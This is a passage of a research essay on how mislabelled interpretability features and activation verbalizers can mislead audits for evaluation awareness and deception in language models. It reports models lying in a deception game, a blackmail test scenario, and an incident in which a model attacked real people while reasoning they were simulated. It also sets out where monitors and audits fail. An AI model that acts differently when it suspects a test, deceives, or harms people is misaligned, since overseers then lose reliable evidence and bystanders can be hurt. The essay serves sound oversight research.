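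Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the explanation and a noisy version of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy version lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to infer that the original points right, so the explanation now receives a reward. Across Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness, slowed the growth of unsupported claims, and produced fewer writing defects than the standard method.

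It slows the growth of false claims but doesn't reverse the incentive. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward still favours predicting activations over agreeing with the source, so unsupported wording can still increase it. They say they decided against simply penalising claims that the source doesn't support because that would bias explanations away from information found only in the activations, which is the information a verbalizer is meant to reveal.

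Denamganaï proposes adding false accounts that closely resemble the true one to the training objective, so that the verbalizer would have to write explanations that favour the true account. This would need accounts known to be true, which are easy to get for the topic of a conversation but very hard to get for a model's awareness.

Šekrst and Geld suggest printing the part of an explanation that identifies an activation separately from the part that says what the activation does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until it passes a test. Researchers could start the test by editing the doubtful clause. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score never supported the clause. If it does change, they can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

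### Making the two models differ

None of these changes would show whose self-concept an explanation reflects. To find out, researchers would have to give the verbalizer and the target different self-concepts, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues did with facts. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to claim awareness and another to deny it, build a verbalizer from each, and have both verbalizers read both targets. All four combinations should use the same passages, none written by either target. The invented figures below are the share of explanations that attribute awareness to the target.

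| | Target claims awareness | Target denies awareness |
|---|---|---|
| **Verbalizer claims awareness** | 30% | 22% |
| **Verbalizer denies awareness** | 18% | 10% |

Changing only the target moves the result by 8 points, so the explanations carry some information about the target, but changing only the verbalizer moves the result by 12 points. Someone who built each verbalizer from its own target, as NLAs do, would see only the 30% and 10% results and could easily attribute the whole 20-point difference to the targets.

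A 12-point effect could mean that one verbalizer projects, that the other suppresses correct reports, or both, so some of the passages should be ones where tests on the target have already settled the answer. The ship's computer control from the earlier experiment would also be necessary, in case the fine-tuning had only made the word "aware" more common. The compute required is manageable for an open model. The Anthropic team's reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours per verbalizer.

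## What projected labels do to audits for situational awareness

Auditors will rarely have time to build a second verbalizer or test every suspect feature before a model's release, so they often have to work with whatever labels they have. An audit for situational awareness that uses a labelled SAE might go like this:

1. Search the labels for words such as "test", "evaluation" and "awareness".
2. Select the most promising features.
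3. Check how strongly they respond on a transcript, such as one where the model could have cheated but didn't.
4. Steer them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.
5. Conclude that the model did or did not recognise the test.

Wrong labels do the most damage in the first and last steps, the search and the conclusion. Auditors only examine the features their search returns, and they usually reuse the labels' wording in their conclusions. For example, a feature for multiple-choice layouts could respond on the transcript and change the model's answers when steered. If that feature is labelled "awareness of being tested", the auditor will probably write that the model was aware of the test.

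### Why most search results could be wrong

Features that concern the model's own situation are probably rare, which makes even a small error rate a serious problem. In an invented case, 50 of an SAE's 100,000 features really concern the model's situation. The explainer gives 90% of them a label that the search will find, but it also gives a misleading label of the same kind to 0.5% of the other features. The search then returns

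0.9 × 50 = 45 features with correct labels

0.005 × 99,950 ≈ 500 features with wrong labels

Only 45 of the 545 results, or 8%, are what the auditor was looking for. An explainer that caught all 50 would barely help, raising the figure to 9%. Reducing the errors on the other features matters much more:

| Other features with a misleading label | Wrong results | Share of results that are right |
|---|---|---|
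| 0.5% | 500 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 47% |
| 0.005% | 5 | 90% |

Nobody has measured this rate for any explainer. Projection would add to it, and so would chat-heavy examples or a leading prompt.

Checking whether features are active on a transcript removes fewer wrong labels than an auditor might hope. Explainers are most likely to project onto features that respond when a chatbot talks about itself, and those features will often be active on a chatbot's transcript. Suppose 45 features are labelled correctly and 500 are labelled wrongly. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are active on the transcript, the auditor is left with 36 correct labels and 200 wrong ones, so only about 15% are correct.

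Tests with matched texts should work better. If 80% of the correctly labelled features and 5% of the mislabelled ones pass such a test, 36 correctly labelled and 25 mislabelled features remain. A second test with the same pass rates would leave about 29 and 1, provided that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. They won't if, for example, neither test varies the layout of the prompts.

### Features that the search misses

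The explainer in this example also gives five of the 50 relevant features labels that the search will miss. Suppose one of them responds to exam questions, grading instructions and staged emails, because the model uses it to recognise tests of every kind. The explainer reads these varied passages and labels the feature "formal instructions and scenarios". That label is loosely accurate, but a search for "awareness" won't find it.

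An explainer that has learned to deny being aware of anything might miss many more. If it caught only 20 of the 50 and made the same number of false labels, the search would return 520 features instead of 545, and the auditor couldn't tell from that total that 30 had been missed.

Missed features are harder to deal with than false ones because testing the search results can't reveal them. The five in this example are among more than 99,000 others, so a random check would have to cover about 20,000 features to find one. Even if all 45 correctly labelled features are inactive on a transcript, the model may still have recognised the test through one of the five missed ones.

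Better labels can't help when the SAE has no feature for the concept an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave SAEs to agents auditing the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that exploits flaws in reward models. The agents found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. The SAE's training text had not included the documents that taught the model this idea.

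### Reading a transcript without a search

A verbalizer avoids the search because it can describe whatever activations a transcript produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and generated an explanation of the activation at each token. A grader, also a language model, judged whether each explanation showed awareness of a test, and they flagged the transcript if at least one did.

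The team ran the measure on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. For comparison, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

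Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The team found it hard to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. In the published examples, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness (SWE-bench is a benchmark of coding problems), while a description of an Indian chemistry exam did not.

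The SWE-bench explanation describes only the text, not what the model knows. Calling the transcript "evaluation-aware" turns that description into a class 3 claim. The 97% agreement shows that people can apply the grader's rule, but not that the rule identifies awareness.

### One token out of 50

Flagging a transcript because of a single token makes the measure very sensitive to false alarms. If each token has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the tokens are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is

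1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when *p* = 0.1% and 39% when *p* = 1%. A grader that seems accurate on single explanations could therefore flag a large share of ordinary transcripts. If it wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary explanations, it would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts.

The Claude Code result shows that Anthropic's measure did much better than that. Under the same assumption, a rate of 2 in 50, or 4%, corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% per token. But 50 transcripts are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 4% rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result of 6% or 7% on an evaluation would not be clearly above the background rate.

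Tokens in the same transcript are not independent. A conversation about designing evaluations can set off many false alarms, while most other conversations set off none. For a given rate per token, this clustering leads to fewer flagged transcripts than the formula predicts. The background rate also depends on the subject, so coding sessions may be a poor guide to chemistry questions, for example. The team also used ordinary user conversations as controls. Automated checks had flagged some of these as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks, and those look more like alignment tests.

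The measure can miss awareness too. On the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than those in which the model said it suspected a test. If a model voices its suspicion in 20 of 3,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them only about 28% of the time. But sampling can't fully account for the misses, because even the explanations for tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention a test.

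### Three manipulations and an objection

Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect it. In the first of three such manipulations, they compared evaluations with ordinary use.

For the second, they steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this direction increased the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction reduced it. Steering worked even on general-knowledge questions where the model never mentioned a test.

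For the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of flagged transcripts stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. They object to calling it a belief, because a state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the manipulations in the same way.

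This is a good objection to the first and third manipulations, since evaluations are usually more artificial than real requests and the rewriting made them less artificial. The steering result is harder to explain this way because the prompt stayed the same. But the steering direction came from text that mentions testing, so steering may have strengthened a representation of testing as a topic, and that topic would then have appeared in the verbalizer's output.

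Projection could also lead the verbalizer to describe an activation that encoded only "artificial prompt" as "safety evaluation". The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, which may have learned to associate artificial prompts with tests. The low rate on Claude Code transcripts doesn't rule this out, because those prompts were real.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their method can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't voice. They say they have shown only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's presumed belief, not that its values are calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. They call the 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

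The team argues for using the verbalizer rather than asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test. The question could prompt the model to put together clues it had missed at the time, and a deceptive model could lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so the team suspects it has less room to make new inferences. But it is still a full language model, and its invented details show that it can add information that isn't in the activation.

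### Separating format from awareness

Researchers have to vary a prompt's format and purpose separately to tell a belief from a response to formatting. Devbunova did this with the probe that mistook ordinary requests for tests when they were laid out like a benchmark. Neither that probe nor the one trained on all four combinations flagged any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. An auditor who trusted the name "evaluation probe" would have concluded that the model did not recognize these prompts as tests. That could be true, or the probe may have learned only what academic test questions look like.

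In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts in a study of 37 open models. They asked each model to tell evaluations from ordinary use and scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. On chat transcripts, the best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819. On the prompts that separate format from purpose, Gemma 2 9B's chat version fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, so the apparent awareness of tests in these two models was mostly sensitivity to format.

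The activations seemed to hold more information than the answers. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on questions about whether a model was under its developer's oversight, then reworded the questions. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where the model's accuracy fell sharply. But some of the rewordings only added instructions before or after the original text, so the probes could have kept using surface cues in the unchanged text. A different set of probes, tested on the prompts that separate format from purpose, reached 0.63 to 0.75 at their best layers.

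Steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers along a direction for "evaluation" made it label almost every ordinary prompt an evaluation. Steering along random directions did not have this effect. If the "evaluation" direction stood for the kind of awareness that worries auditors, the model should also have become more careful with harmful requests. Instead, it complied with them more often, possibly because it treated them as unreal and therefore harmless. An auditor who relied on the name "evaluation awareness" would have expected the wrong change in behaviour.

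An exploratory analysis in the same paper shows what can happen when researchers choose SAE features by activity instead of by label. For Gemma 3 1B's chat version, the team looked for features with different average activations on evaluations and ordinary requests. Feature 547 averaged 23.1 on evaluations and 15.9 on ordinary requests. Feature 15800 averaged 6.2 and 1.3. Both look like promising signs of evaluation awareness until the averages are broken down by format:

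| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Ordinary requests in a benchmark layout | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Conversational test questions | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary requests | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Feature 547 barely activates on the most obvious tests, and Feature 15800 barely activates on the conversational ones, so neither responds to tests in general. The tokens linked to Feature 15800 include words for "statement" in several languages, so it may track a way of phrasing questions that is common in benchmarks. Choosing features by their activity avoids relying on the explainer's labels, but the auditor still has to name the features and can mislabel them in the same way.

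Larger models may rely less on format to recognize tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters whether prompts came from a test, and had another model classify their reasons. Below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or obviously made-up details. Near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while recalling known benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%.

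These are the models' stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. But a second method, which estimates how much each input token affects the answer, supported the same conclusion. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger one.

The results for small models may therefore exaggerate how much the objection applies to Opus 4.6. They also suggest another complication, since a large model may recognise a famous benchmark from its training data. An explanation that names SWE-bench could reflect that memory, and the same model might fail to recognise a test with new prompts.

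### "Deception" features and lying

An auditor may also check "deception" features to find out whether a model that recognises a test is hiding something. In *The Secret Agenda*, such features were mostly inactive while models lied about their role in a game. Some of the labels gave no reason to expect otherwise, since a feature for "misinformation in news contexts" need not respond to a lie told in a game.

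The researchers then steered more than 100 features with labels related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B. In one version of the game, the model played a secret leader called the Slugmaster and falsely claimed to be a Snail. It kept lying with each feature at its minimum, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and also with that feature at its maximum. Similar adjustments to a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, so steering could control some other topics.

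These results support using steps 3 and 4 of the audit to check labels. An auditor who relied on the search alone would have had a list of "deception" features that neither detected the lies nor controlled them. The study doesn't show that an explainer projected anything, because the labels may still be accurate for text about deception. The model was also lying in a game where it had been instructed to win ruthlessly, so it may have represented the lies as role-play. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and some models played only a few games.

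They also tried working without labels. On 149 prompts that tempted a model into insider trading, patterns across many SAE features separated compliant responses from refusals. When they looked up the labels of some of the most informative features, they found topics such as securities regulation and trade execution. The patterns may therefore reflect the topic of each prompt or response, so an auditor would need matched prompts before calling them signs of dishonesty.

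### "Deception" features and claims of consciousness

The conclusion of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) depends even more on labels. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to focus continuously on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. As it answered, they steered random groups of two to four features labeled as related to deception or roleplay. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16% when they amplified them.

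If the labels are right, the model claimed consciousness more often when it was less inclined to deceive. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They support this with a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, so they propose that the features may relate to honesty in general. They say the results are not direct evidence of consciousness.

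The argument depends on the labels describing how the features affect the model's answers, and there is reason to doubt that they do. One feature is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If that label is right, amplifying the feature should make the model act more like a person, and so claim more often to be conscious. Instead, the model denied being conscious more often. Berg and colleagues treat this kind of surprise as evidence against roleplay, but we would see the same result if the label described the feature's effect poorly.

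*The Secret Agenda* gives another reason for doubt. Suppressing a feature labeled "tactical deception" didn't stop the model from lying about being a Snail in the game. Berg and colleagues used a feature with the same label, and both studies used Goodfire's SAE features for the same model. If suppressing this feature made the model more honest in general, it should have lied less often in the game. The comparison isn't exact, since the game study used more extreme settings and a very different prompt, and Berg and colleagues combined several features.

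One possible explanation that doesn't involve honesty is that suppressing the features weakens the model's trained denials of consciousness. Berg and colleagues looked for a general weakening of safety training and found no systematic change in responses about violence, sex, politics or self-harm. Suppression also produced no claims of experience after their three control prompts. These results make a general effect on trained behaviour less likely, but suppression could still have a narrower effect on denials, and Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out partial interference with training.

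Like the deception game, the study is limited as evidence about projection because nobody tested whether the explainer's self-concept affected the labels. It does show how much a label can change the interpretation of results. If the explainer had called these features "guarded or scripted answers", the same figures would suggest that a less guarded model says more about consciousness, but not that the denials are lies.

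### When a model really does suspect a test

A model can be aware that it is being evaluated even if its feature labels are wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. As in the original incident, the model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated as part of the evaluation. An auditor can learn this without feature labels, so disproving a label wouldn't change the finding.

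If a model suspects a test in almost every evaluation, wrong labels become harder to catch. For example, an explainer might label a feature "awareness of being evaluated" when it actually responds to the marker at the start of every assistant turn. In a set of 100 test transcripts, the feature would be active in every one. If the model suspected a test in 95 of them, the label would appear to be right 95% of the time, and only the other five could expose the mistake. An auditor would need many more conversations where the model doesn't suspect a test, preferably with the same format.

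A suspicion can also be real but mistaken. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for its conclusion. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

The people in the original incident were real, so a label such as "recognises that the scenario is simulated" would be wrong for a feature behind that reasoning. Words like "aware", "knows" and "recognises" imply the model is right. "Represents the scenario as simulated" would be safer, and tests on the feature could support it without settling whether the scenario was simulated.

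Auditors may come to rely more on internal evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report on the same institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, found that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, more conclusions will rest on features and the labels that explainers generate for them.

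### What to report beside a label

Nayan and colleagues recommend that any claim of evaluation awareness pass at least three checks. The compared prompts should have the same meaning, a harmless control task should show almost no effect, and the result should hold across formats. For claims about a model's internals, they also recommend steering with random directions as a control and checking that the model's other abilities remain intact.

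A claim that rests on a label needs some further details, because readers can't judge the wording without knowing where it came from. This is how an auditor might report the invented feature from the start of this section:

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The label and its class | "awareness of being tested", class 3 |
| Where the label came from | The explainer's name, the full prompt, and 40 activating examples from chatbot conversations |
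| Other labels for the feature | A second explainer wrote "multiple-choice questions", and a person who hadn't seen either label wrote "exam questions" |
| How the auditor found it | A search returned 545 of 100,000 features, and tests supported the labels of 4 out of a random 40 |
| What the search may have missed | A comparison of activity on tests and ordinary requests found 12 more candidates with unrelated labels |
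| Response when format and purpose vary separately | Active on 95% of benchmark questions, 91% of ordinary requests in the same layout, and 6% of conversational tests |
| False alarms | 0.1% of tokens in ordinary use, or about 5% of transcripts with 50 tokens each |
| Steering | Changes the model's choice of answer letter but not its willingness to cheat, and random directions do neither |

An auditor who uses a verbalizer should also report what the verbalizer writes when given a blank input, and whether a verbalizer with a different self-concept describes the same activations in the same way.

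With these details, a reader can see that the label is wrong. The feature responds to the layout of multiple-choice questions, so its activity on a transcript is almost no evidence about whether the model recognised a test. The auditor should replace the label and remove any conclusion about awareness that depended on it.
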